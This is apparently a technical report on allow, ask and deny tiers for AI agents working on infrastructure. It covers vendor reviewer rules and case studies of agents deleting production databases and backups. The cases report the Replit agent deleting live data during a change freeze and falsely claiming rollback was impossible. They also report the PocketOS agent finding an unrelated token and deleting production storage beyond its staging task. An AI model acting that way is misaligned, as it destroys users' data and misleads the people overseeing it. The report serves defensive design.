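An average doesn't distinguish a frequent small loss from a rare ruinous one. Suppose a request has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss. Allowing it costs $20 on average, asking $11 and denying $30, so the formula puts it in the ask tier. A company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably reject that result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a second test, so that an agent may proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a severe loss is below a fixed limit. If the company set that limit at one in a million, the request would move to the deny tier, because asking would still leave a five in a million chance of the loss.

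The formula also treats *p* and *L* as unrelated. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes but not for prompt injection, since an attacker will aim for whichever available action does the most damage. If an agent reads text from strangers, the estimate of *p* for its most dangerous operations should be higher than its ordinary error rate suggests.

Estimating *p* is hard even without an attacker, and a reviewing model's estimate may shift with the stakes. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers. Each gave one estimate after a prompt that described a costly kind of error and another after a prompt with equal costs. When the same decision threshold was applied to both, the equal-cost estimate led to lower losses for all four reviewers. An engineer who uses a model to estimate *p* should therefore ask for the estimate first and factor in *L* afterwards.

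Neither *c* nor *r* is constant. Because of approval fatigue, moving a doubtful command into the ask tier makes the other reviews a little worse. Waiting for an answer also delays the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask. For infrastructure, this favours quick read-only checks before a prompt. In the cancelled-job incident described earlier, the agent could have looked up the job's owner and shown the user the name, which would have made the review quicker and better.

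Denial can do more harm than *h*, because the person who takes over the job may make the same mistake, and a frustrated user may turn the protection off. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the harm done when a reviewer stops a correct request. That harm may be modest, since Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution by another route after more than half of the denials.

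Finally, the formula assesses each action separately, so small purchases can each pass and still add up to a disastrous bill. Thakker told Help Net Security that agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. His policy therefore also ends the session when spending or running time reaches a cap.

### Operations by tier

The placements below are judgements that apply the cost comparison to a production system where a person can answer prompts and the agent's credential permits every operation listed. A company with unusual losses should move rows to different tiers. Terraform creates infrastructure from files that describe it. `terraform plan` shows the changes it would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes what the files manage. Object storage holds files in containers called buckets.

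| Area | Operation | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Read disk use and running processes | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Servers | Restart a stateless service | Allow | Brief interruption, no data at risk |
| Servers | Install updates or reboot | Ask | The right time depends on who is using the server |
| Servers | Format a disk | Deny | Destroys the contents at once |
| Kubernetes | `kubectl get`, `describe` and `logs`, except on secrets | Allow | Only inspects the cluster |
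| Kubernetes | Delete a pod or drain a machine | Ask | Kubernetes replaces the pod but not the work in progress |
| Kubernetes | Create something that runs on every machine or intercepts cluster traffic | Ask | One fault can affect the whole cluster |
| Kubernetes | Delete a storage claim or a namespace | Deny | Often deletes the disks too; a namespace contains many claims |
| Terraform | `terraform plan` on files the team trusts | Allow | Shows changes without making them; untrusted files could run programs during the plan |
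| Terraform | Apply a saved plan that deletes no stored data | Ask | A reviewer can read the exact changes |
| Terraform | `terraform destroy`, or a plan that deletes stored data | Deny | One command can remove a whole environment |
| Databases | Run queries through a read-only account | Allow | The database rejects changes |
| Databases | Resize a database or change its structure | Ask | May interrupt service, and the timing matters |
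| Databases | Drop a database or empty a table | Deny | Recovery depends on a backup |
| Object storage | List the files in a bucket | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Object storage | Overwrite or delete one named file | Ask | The old version may be the only copy |
| Object storage | Delete a bucket, or files in bulk | Deny | A wrong pattern can match far too much |
| Networks | Look up an address or test a connection | Allow | Helps diagnosis and changes nothing |
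| Networks | Change a DNS record, certificate or firewall rule | Ask | An error can cut off users, but an engineer can correct it |
| Networks | Open a tunnel from an internal service to the public internet | Deny | Strangers may get in before anyone notices |
| Access rights | List roles and who holds them | Allow | Changes nothing |
| Access rights | Grant a role to a named person or program | Ask | Only the user knows who should have it |
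| Access rights | Change the agent's own rights or rules | Deny | Could undo every other denial |
| Logging | Search the logs | Allow | Most repairs start here |
| Logging | Change how much detail a service records | Ask | Can raise costs or hide a fault |
| Logging | Delete audit logs or turn auditing off | Deny | Removes the evidence of later mistakes |
| Backups | List backups and check their age | Allow | Changes nothing |
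| Backups | Restore a backup | Ask | May replace newer data in a live database |
| Backups | Delete backups, shorten how long they last or stop making them | Deny | Removes the remedy for other losses |

Some sources would use the deny tier less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that sends every irreversible action to a person, along with any action that goes over budget or is too unlikely to succeed. Thakker's policy likewise requires the agent to stop and ask before deleting anything in shared infrastructure. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) is closer to the table. It sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage, denies the dangerous ones first, allows the low-risk ones and leaves the rest to a person.

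The disagreement is about *r*. Asking may be enough for many of the denied operations if a careful engineer checks every deletion request against the plan, but not if the request is the fortieth prompt of the afternoon.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss recording breaches reliably instead of preventing them, and conclude that this works only if nobody can tamper with the record. An agent that can delete its own audit log therefore weakens every control that relies on finding mistakes afterwards. Requiring a person to approve the deletion, which the six cyber security agencies would accept, still relies on that person's decision at the prompt.

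### Disputed placements

**Reading secrets.** A command that displays a password changes nothing, but it can still be unsafe to allow, because the agent could later use the password for something else or send it elsewhere. It is also easy to allow by accident. A rule that allows `kubectl get *` also allows `kubectl get secret -o yaml`, which prints a cluster's secrets in a form that anyone can decode.

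Thakker would bar the agent from opening any file that contains secrets, such as `.env` files or SSH keys, and would keep credentials out of its environment. Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code's auto mode are more permissive, and let an agent read a `.env` file and send a credential to the service it belongs to. The reviewing model blocks the agent from printing a live credential into the conversation or a file and, from version 2.1.257, from requesting the cloud machine's own credentials. Gold (2026), an engineer with decades of infrastructure experience, goes further in *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, giving agents access to secrets including SSH private keys and an email password. Gold keeps these secrets in a vault, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values.

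Gold and Thakker disagree less than they seem to, because both separate using a secret from seeing it. Thakker recommends a proxy that attaches a short-lived credential to each request, so the agent has no credential to leak. But the proxy doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. If the proxy adds credentials to any request the agent makes, it becomes a confused deputy, and if all agents share one credential behind it, the logs don't show which agent made a request. A sensible division is to deny displaying production secrets, allow their use through a proxy for named services, and ask about everything else.

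A **production deploy** puts a new version of a program into service. Engineers can often reverse one by deploying the previous version, which keeps *L* moderate, but a bad version may corrupt data before anyone notices. By default, Anthropic's reviewing model blocks production deploys unless the user has specifically asked for one, and Thakker wants the agent to stop and ask first. Both positions amount to putting production deploys in the ask tier.

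Recognising a deploy is harder, because in many companies pushing code to the main branch starts one automatically. In March 2026, Anthropic listed direct pushes to the main branch among the actions its reviewer blocked. According to the current documentation, the reviewer allows pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default one, but still checks their content and judges branches with names such as `production` separately. A team whose main branch deploys automatically should add its own ask rule for pushes, or protect the branch in the version control system, as Thakker recommends. The reviewer does catch another indirect way to deploy, a comment such as `/deploy` that instructs a bot to act.

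`terraform apply` can add a label to a server or replace a production database. Anthropic's defaults distinguish these cases by effect, blocking plans that destroy resources and changes to infrastructure that the company has marked as protected. An ordinary apply can therefore run without a prompt. Thakker asks about every apply because it changes shared infrastructure.

Asking is the better default only if the reviewer sees the plan. A prompt that shows just `terraform apply` gives the reviewer nothing to judge, so *r* is close to zero. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that file, so an engineer can approve specific changes, and ordinary software can search the plan for deletions before the prompt appears. Running `terraform apply` without the saved file computes a new plan, which may differ from the one the engineer read.

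**Deletion in test environments.** If the data is disposable, a wrong deletion takes a few minutes to fix, and asking for approval each time would be a waste. Agents that build and dismantle test systems all day need to be able to delete without asking. But agents sometimes mistake live resources for test ones, as happened with the developer whose test folder led to live files.

A small error rate is enough to wipe out the saving. Suppose one "test" deletion in 10,000 hits a production database worth $2 million. That adds $200 to the expected cost of each deletion, far more than the $30 it costs to have a person do it. A label such as "staging" in a resource's name therefore isn't enough to put its deletion in the allow tier, but a separate cloud account is, provided that the agent's credential can't reach production from it.

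Anthropic instead bases the boundary on who created the resource. Its reviewer lets an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but blocks it from removing a data-holding resource it didn't create unless the user named that resource. This rule doesn't require reliable labels and works well for short tasks. It helps less with an environment left over from last week, because the new session didn't create it.

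### What the vendors tell their reviewing models to block

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published which kinds of action their reviewing models should stop. Anthropic's March 2026 article sorts its rules into four groups, and OpenAI lists four categories.

| Anthropic's group | Examples | Closest category at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Deleting cloud storage in bulk; sending internal data outside | Destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage; sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations |
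| Degrade security posture | Disabling logging; changing the agent's own permissions | Broad or persistent weakening of security |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories; searching credential stores for usable tokens | Probing for credentials or session data |
| Bypass review or affect others | Deploying to production; changing jobs the agent didn't create | No separate category |

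The two lists agree on destruction, leaks, weakened security and the search for credentials, which cover most of the denied operations in the table of operations. They differ mainly in the last row. OpenAI's categories concentrate on serious or lasting harm, and a production deploy or a change to a colleague's job may be fully reversible. Anthropic's reviewer also protects the people who share a system with the user, which is useful for infrastructure work because most systems are shared.

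Both vendors let the user's wishes change the outcome. Besides the hard denials described earlier, Anthropic has soft denials, which a user can clear by explicitly requesting the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push (which overwrites shared history), but "force-push this branch" does. OpenAI's reviewer approves some risky actions that the user explicitly requests, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action, although OpenAI notes that the reviewer may deny it again.

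In the cost formula, an explicit request lowers *p* and leaves *L* unchanged. Such a request is a good reason to lift a block on a force push, because a colleague may still have a copy of the old history. It is a weaker reason when the loss would be enormous, because a user can name the wrong storage bucket even in a clear request.

All of Anthropic's built-in denials are soft except the one on sending data outside. A user can therefore get a bulk deletion of cloud storage or a `terraform destroy` past the reviewer by naming the target. Anyone who wants the stricter placements has to add them. Anthropic recommends ordinary deny rules in the administrator's settings for actions that must never run, because Claude Code applies those rules before it consults the reviewer. A soft denial in the same settings is weaker because a developer's own exception can override it.

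### Tiers by agent role

The right tier for an operation also depends on the agent's job. A request to change a firewall is normal from a network agent but suspicious from one that summarises log files, so *p* differs. The log agent never needs to change a firewall, so denying the request does almost no harm. An agent with a narrow role can therefore have a much longer deny list without slowing anyone down.

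*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes five roles. A `readonly` agent explores and reviews, and a `scribe` writes only in declared folders. Neither has shell access. An `operations` agent handles version control and deployment, a `specialist` writes or analyses code, and an `orchestrator` coordinates the others with unrestricted tools. Software checks each agent's definition at installation and rejects it if it includes tools outside the agent's role.

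This enforces least privilege for the first two roles. It does less for the other three, since any agent with a shell can run any command its credential permits. Madatha adds a list of blocked commands that applies to every role, including the orchestrator. The patterns come from past software supply chain attacks, such as piping a downloaded script into a shell, but none of the published patterns covers deleting a volume or a backup. An infrastructure team would have to add its own patterns for these deletions.

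Few teams seem to set such limits. In a survey of public code repositories, Madatha found declared permission boundaries in under 1% of agent configuration files, compared with 33% of the files that define automated workflows on GitHub. The comparison is based on only 31 confirmed cases, so the gap is more informative than the exact percentages.

A service can also enforce a role itself. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes a limit on what agents may do in the company's data platform, which can only remove rights, whatever rights their user has. In its example, agents can read data throughout an account but write only to a sandbox database, and they can't take on any of four administrative or governance roles. Because the database applies the limit, rewording a command doesn't change the result. The limit covers Snowflake's own agents and outside agents that identify themselves as agents,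 so an outside agent that logs in with a person's password may not be covered.

Thakker addresses that problem by ruling out borrowed logins. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company would have its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. An infrastructure agent working for one engineer would carry its own identity and the engineer's, and could do only what both are allowed to do.

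## Case reports of agents destroying data and backups

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of three small organisations, and the person in charge of each published an account. All three recovered their data from copies that the owner had given up on or had not known existed. The accounts are detailed enough to trace how a routine task led to each deletion and to judge which permission tier, if any, would have prevented it.

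### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a coding platform where users describe a program in plain language and an agent writes it. The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The agent could change live data because a Replit app used a single database for both testing and real customers. SaaStr admits in its account of the incident that its team had never considered this possibility. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

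Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but it was only an instruction because Replit offered no way to enforce one. During the freeze, some database queries came back empty, and the agent then ran commands that deleted the live data. SaaStr's account links the eleven warnings mentioned earlier to unauthorised code changes and doesn't say that any of them mentioned the database. Lemkin announced the deletion on X on 18 July. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he had complained the day before that the agent was inventing data and reports to cover up bugs.

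Replit kept checkpoints of each project, including its database, but the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr later recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature and its effect on databases. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. SFist (2025) reported a week later that Lemkin was still using Replit.

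The ask tier would probably have been enough, since a user who has just ordered a freeze has no reason to approve a command that deletes data. A deny rule would have worked too, but because there was only one database, it would also have blocked ordinary work on test data. Within days, Replit instead began to give apps separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze.

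### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He described what followed in his newsletter alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

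To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, against Claude's advice to keep the two separate. He was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission prompts, so it could change or delete anything in the project without his approval.

Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old laptop when he switched to a new one. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. Claude was already creating them when he noticed the number. He stopped Claude and told it to remove only the new duplicates.

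During the cleanup, Grigorev copied the old state file across in an archive. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old file replaced the current one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time, and he thought that made sense. The command would have removed only the duplicates if the current state file had still been in place, but with the old one it removed the course platform's database, network and servers, along with two and a half years of students' work.

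Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but the deletion happened because Grigorev, while correcting it, restored the real state file when the agent was still cleaning up.

The automatic nightly snapshots disappeared with the database. In the interview, Grigorev blames AWS for deleting a managed database's backups along with the database, which he hadn't known it would do. AWS's support staff told him at the time that the deletion request had explicitly covered everything.

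He had to upgrade his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, before he could get technical help. Support then found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account, and AWS restored it about a day after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Without that snapshot, he writes, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

A prompt before `terraform destroy` probably would not have prevented the deletion, because Grigorev saw the proposal and agreed with it. A deny rule would have blocked the command even with prompts switched off. The ask tier could have helped earlier in the evening, before the first `terraform apply`. Grigorev recognised at once that a hundred new resources was wrong, and a prompt would have given him time to say so before Terraform created the duplicates that later needed cleaning up.

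The newsletter and the interview describe different precautions, apparently because he changed his mind between them. In the newsletter, agents no longer run any Terraform commands, and he is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. By the time of the interview, he had decided that a second account was too much work for one person and had given the new site its own Terraform project in the same account. Both sources mention deletion protection and backup copies outside Terraform's control. According to the newsletter, an automated job also restores the latest backup every night and queries the restored copy to check that it works.

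### Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent destroyed production data at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, in the code editor Cursor, and was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The company's founder published an account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also dates the deletion to 24 April.

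The agent found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could delete storage.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have had a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but that Crane's covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane was therefore wrong about environments, but he seems to have been right about operations, because none of the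 tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of action. The only option with that restriction is a separate login scheme for outside applications.

The agent used `curl`, a general tool for sending web requests, to call Railway's `volumeDelete` operation. In nine seconds, the call deleted a volume that turned out to hold production data. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but the older interface the agent called carried it out immediately.

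The volume's backups were also lost, because wiping a volume deletes all its backups, according to the Railway documentation that Crane quotes. The most recent copy he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that nobody had a record of.

Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, so the outcome was better than Crane's post suggests. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science (*I violated every principle I was given*). The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)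 records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, but the data was missing for about three days. The 30 hours in Crane's post are how long he had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands. A prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, which might have alarmed an attentive reviewer. But the volume number in the prompt would not have shown that this was a production volume, so a reviewer who shared the agent's assumption that it belonged to staging might have approved the command. A deny rule for Railway's own command-line program would not have blocked the `curl` request. A token without permission to delete storage would have prevented the deletion whatever command the agent used.

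Since the incident, Railway has made every deletion through its interface reversible for 48 hours, and it also delays the deletion of backups. The user sungkhum asked about such changes in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply confirmed the grace period. Another user in the thread still hoped for keys with narrower permissions.

### Less certain reports from autumn 2026

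A developer whose test folder linked to live files through junctions reportedly lost those files in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, rebuilding the folder was one of eleven repair jobs, and the other ten went smoothly. Reddit readers blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. A sandbox confined to the test folder could have prevented the loss if it checked where each junction led. The story rests on one Reddit post that no longer exists, and TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* treats it as an allegation.

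In October, the Swedish television programme *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished edit a few weeks before its premiere. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. The premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

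The broadcaster, TV4, disputes the agent's role. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then that no agent had acted on its own, and finally that its inquiry had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Both versions could be true if an employee told an agent to clear some space. Neither TV4 nor Mastiff has published what the agent was for or which command removed the files, so outsiders can't tell which permission tier would have applied.

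In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find the notes and the current syllabus deleted. Tom's Hardware reports that the files were still in Dropbox.

### A human comparison: GitLab, January 2017

Engineers made the same kind of mistake before agents existed. In 2017, the software hosting service GitLab ran its website on a primary database, with a secondary copy on another server. On 31 January, the copying between them broke down under heavy load. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer tried to restart it, which required emptying the data folder on the secondary. The engineer had full access to both servers and ran the deletion on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped it a second or two later, but about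 300 GB had already been deleted.

Every ordinary means of recovery then failed. The secondary was already empty. There were no daily backups because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time. The receiving mail server rejected the emails warning of these errors. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were sufficient.

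GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier for a test. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the changes made after the snapshot, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

A confirmation prompt would have helped little because the engineer was sure they were on the right server. GitLab chose to label its servers more clearly and improve its backups instead of blocking commands. It argued that a safer version of the delete command would protect against one kind of accident, but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

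That reasoning applies less well to agents. GitLab's engineers had to be able to empty a data folder because nobody else was there to do it. When an agent is denied a command, an engineer can still run it.

### The cases compared

| | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent | Agent, with the user's agreement | Agent | Engineer |
| Task | Build an app | Move a website, then remove duplicates | Routine work in staging | Repair a database copy |
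| Access | The only database | Whole Terraform project, no prompts | Token for the whole account | Both database servers |
| Destructive step | Database commands during a freeze | `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file | One `volumeDelete` request | Deletion on the wrong server |
| Backups | Intact, though the agent denied it | Deleted with the database | Deleted with the volume | Missing or switched off |
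| Recovery | Replit's rollback | Hidden AWS snapshot, about a day | Railway's disaster backup, about three days | Snapshot taken for a test, about 18 hours |
| Data lost for good | None reported | None reported | None reported | About six hours of changes |
| Would a prompt have stopped it? | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Would a deny rule have stopped it? | Yes, but it would also block test work | Yes | Only if it covered web requests | Yes, but it would also block the repair |

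In three of the four cases, someone ran a normal operation on the wrong target. Removing duplicates, deleting a staging volume and emptying a secondary database are all reasonable. An approval prompt that shows only the command doesn't help a reviewer who is also mistaken about the target, as the person was at DataTalks.Club and GitLab. This supports putting such deletions in the deny tier even when most of them would be harmless.

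The backups failed for different reasons, but in every case the owner learned the backups' condition only after the deletion. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single command deleted both the data and its ordinary backups, and only copies it couldn't reach survived.

### What such reports can show

In the PocketOS case of April 2026, an agent with a staging task searched out a token and used it on production storage. One well-documented case is enough to prove that data can be lost this way, and anyone who keeps tokens in files can check for the same weakness.

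The reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent ran Terraform or came across a powerful token and did no harm. The public cases are also unusual. Lemkin was posting daily about his experiment when it went wrong, and Crane ended his post by asking reporters to contact him. A company that quietly restores its database has little reason to tell anyone. According to the published accounts, the agents in all three main cases ran on Anthropic's models, but comparing the safety of different vendors' models would require knowing how much infrastructure work each vendor's models do.

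Retelling makes the record less reliable. Tom's Hardware's November article on Baude mentions the PocketOS deletion but not the recovery, and the Swedish case but not TV4's denial. Someone counting lost databases from headlines would count PocketOS as a permanent loss, and might count it several times.

First-hand accounts also have gaps. The Stack notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and it questions whether a nine-day-old project counts as production. Grigorev quotes Claude's proposal to run `terraform destroy` differently in his two accounts, so at least one version must be a paraphrase. In one, Claude calls the command "cleaner and simpler"; in the other, it calls deleting resources one by one boring. GitLab's report, which gives a timed sequence of commands and explains why each backup failed, is much more complete than any account of the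 agent cases. A comparable report on an agent would include the full log of tool calls and the permission settings in force.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent's admission on the record, and many headlines described it the same way.

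A language model writes such an answer like any other text, by continuing the conversation. This one contained the safety rules, the deletion and a question from an unhappy user, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely continuation. The apology may be accurate, but nothing guarantees that it describes how the deletion came about. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, which would push them towards accepting blame. *Bad Vibes* (Goudet Alvim, 2026) argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. Futurism calls Crane's account not wholly reliable because it depends so heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

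The only system rule that the PocketOS agent quotes forbids destructive `git` commands and doesn't mention volumes or web requests. The agent reasonably interpreted the rule as also covering the deletion, but the quoted text doesn't prove that Cursor had given the agent a rule against deleting storage.

Replit's agent made false statements that anyone could check. It told Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025), but the project was nine days old. It also said that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but they were intact. Its explanation that it "panicked" at the empty query results deserves no more trust, though SaaStr and several news reports repeated it as a finding.

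An agent's confession can still give investigators something to check, such as whether staging and production share a volume. The logs are better evidence of what the agent did. To learn why it did it, someone would have to repeat the task many times with one condition changed, such as removing the token or rewording the rule, and compare how often the agent deletes the volume. No published account describes such a test.

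### Who was responsible

Crane blames both of his vendors, Railway more than Cursor. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had followed vendors' advice by choosing the most capable model and writing its own safety rules. Railway let one request destroy a volume and its backups without confirmation, and the day before, it had promoted a new way to connect agents to its platform. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane gave more weight to the systems around the model than to the model's decision.

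Goudet Alvim considers this an attempt to blame software for Crane's own decisions. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, agrees that such broad tokens are a terrible idea but criticizes PocketOS for storing one with its code. PocketOS also had no recent backup of its own outside Railway.

Grigorev, by contrast, wrote that the incident was his fault. He had relied on the agent to run Terraform and on backups he had never fully tested. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* likewise attributes the loss to poor supervision. In the interview, Grigorev adds that the real problem was a process he had set up himself that let Claude reach production at all.

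Replit's Masad called the deletion unacceptable and changed the product, but The Stack wrote that Lemkin should have read the manual. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that companies should never rely on AI guardrails alone and should apply the controls that professional developers already use.

When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement about PocketOS from Cursor or Anthropic. The agent had deleted storage that nobody asked it to touch, using a token that nobody had given it for the task. Both the model and the program that ran its command failed, even if better controls elsewhere would have prevented the harm.

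On the published evidence, Railway bears the most responsibility for the data loss at PocketOS. It knew the danger, because it already delayed deletions that people made through its dashboard. It also gave customers no way to create a token limited to managing domains. Grigorev's case is different because he had overruled a warning, turned off the prompts and agreed to the final command.

Crane's first demand was that providers require a confirmation an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway chose a delay instead. A confirmation stops an agent that acts without its user's knowledge, as happened at PocketOS, but Grigorev would probably have confirmed the deletion. With a 48-hour delay, he could have cancelled it as soon as he saw the website was down.

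## Why destroying storage and backups is refused outright, and how the refusal is enforced

A company can recover from most of an agent's mistakes as long as it has a good copy of its data. If a faulty script empties a table, an engineer can restore last night's backup and lose only a few hours of changes. Deleting that backup causes no visible harm at first, but the company could then lose the whole table to the same faulty script, a failed disk or an intruder.

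### The case for a hard stop

In the ask tier, it is acceptable for a reviewer to sometimes approve the wrong request because someone can usually repair the result using backups. If the reviewer wrongly approves deleting the backups, that also removes the means of repairing later mistakes.

Deletion is also too fast for a user to interrupt, as happened at PocketOS, but it is seldom urgent. Elastic's *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed*, a guide for security teams, describes deleting a backup store or removing its lock as "high-impact, rare operations". If an unneeded terabyte of snapshots costs $50 a month, leaving it for a week until a person can look at it costs about $12.

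Most emergencies that seem to call for a deletion have a reversible remedy. An engineer can enlarge a full disk, close public access to an exposed bucket, or temporarily disable a suspect encryption key. AWS recommends that anyone unsure about deleting a key disable it instead. AWS also doesn't track how much data a key has encrypted, so a reviewer asked to approve a deletion has to work out from past usage what would become unreadable, and few people will do that at an approval prompt.

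An engineer can still run the command personally, which takes a few minutes. This is a better check than approving one the agent wrote, because the engineer has to find the backup store and type its name.

Security standards already apply a similar rule to people. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures, has three maturity levels. Under ASD's *Regular backups*, ordinary accounts can't change or delete backups even at the lowest level. According to Microsoft, the second level extends the ban to privileged accounts other than those of backup administrators, and the third includes backup administrators until a backup's retention period ends. AWS's *Regular backups* makes an exception for "break glass" accounts, which companies reserve for emergencies. An agent that patches servers needs a privileged account, so the second level would bar it from deleting backups.

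### What a separate backup is worth

A backup is worth much less if the same event can destroy both it and the live data. Suppose a hypothetical company has a 2% chance each year of losing its live data, and its backup has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.02% a year, or about once in 5,000 years.

Now suppose the backup sits in the same account, and half of the events that destroy the live data also delete the backup. The chance of losing both rises fiftyfold, to about 1% a year, even though the backup is as reliable as before.

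In general, if *q* is the chance of losing the live data, *b* is the chance that the backup fails by itself, and *s* is the share of live-data losses that also delete the backup:

```
Chance of losing both = q × (s + (1 - s) × b)
```

| Share of losses that also delete the backup (*s*) | Yearly chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.22% |
| Half | 1.01% |

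If even one loss in a hundred also deletes the backup, the risk of permanent loss doubles. When *s* is large, making the backup more reliable barely helps. If half of the losses also delete the backup, making it ten times more reliable only lowers the chance of permanent loss from 1.01% to 1.00%. Adding a second backup that the same credential can delete is no better, but adding one out of that credential's reach, with the same 1% failure rate, lowers the chance to about 0.01%.

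Nobody has published a measurement of *s* for agents, and the losses at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS are too few to estimate it from. An engineer can still bring *s* close to zero by keeping every credential that can delete the backup out of the agent's reach.

### Which operations count as destruction

A deny list that covers only commands with "delete" in their names misses several ways to lose data.

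| Operation | How it causes a loss |
|---|---|
| Delete a volume, database or storage claim | Removes the live data and, in some services, its backups |
| Delete snapshots | Removes the points to which an engineer could return |
| Delete a bucket or backup store | Removes every copy in it |
| Shorten retention | Makes the service delete older copies on its own schedule |
| Switch off versioning | Later changes to a file may leave no earlier version |
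| Destroy an encryption key | Leaves the data in place but unreadable |
| Stop the backup job | Lets the existing copies age and expire |
| Remove a lock, soft delete or deletion protection | Destroys nothing, but allows the next request to |

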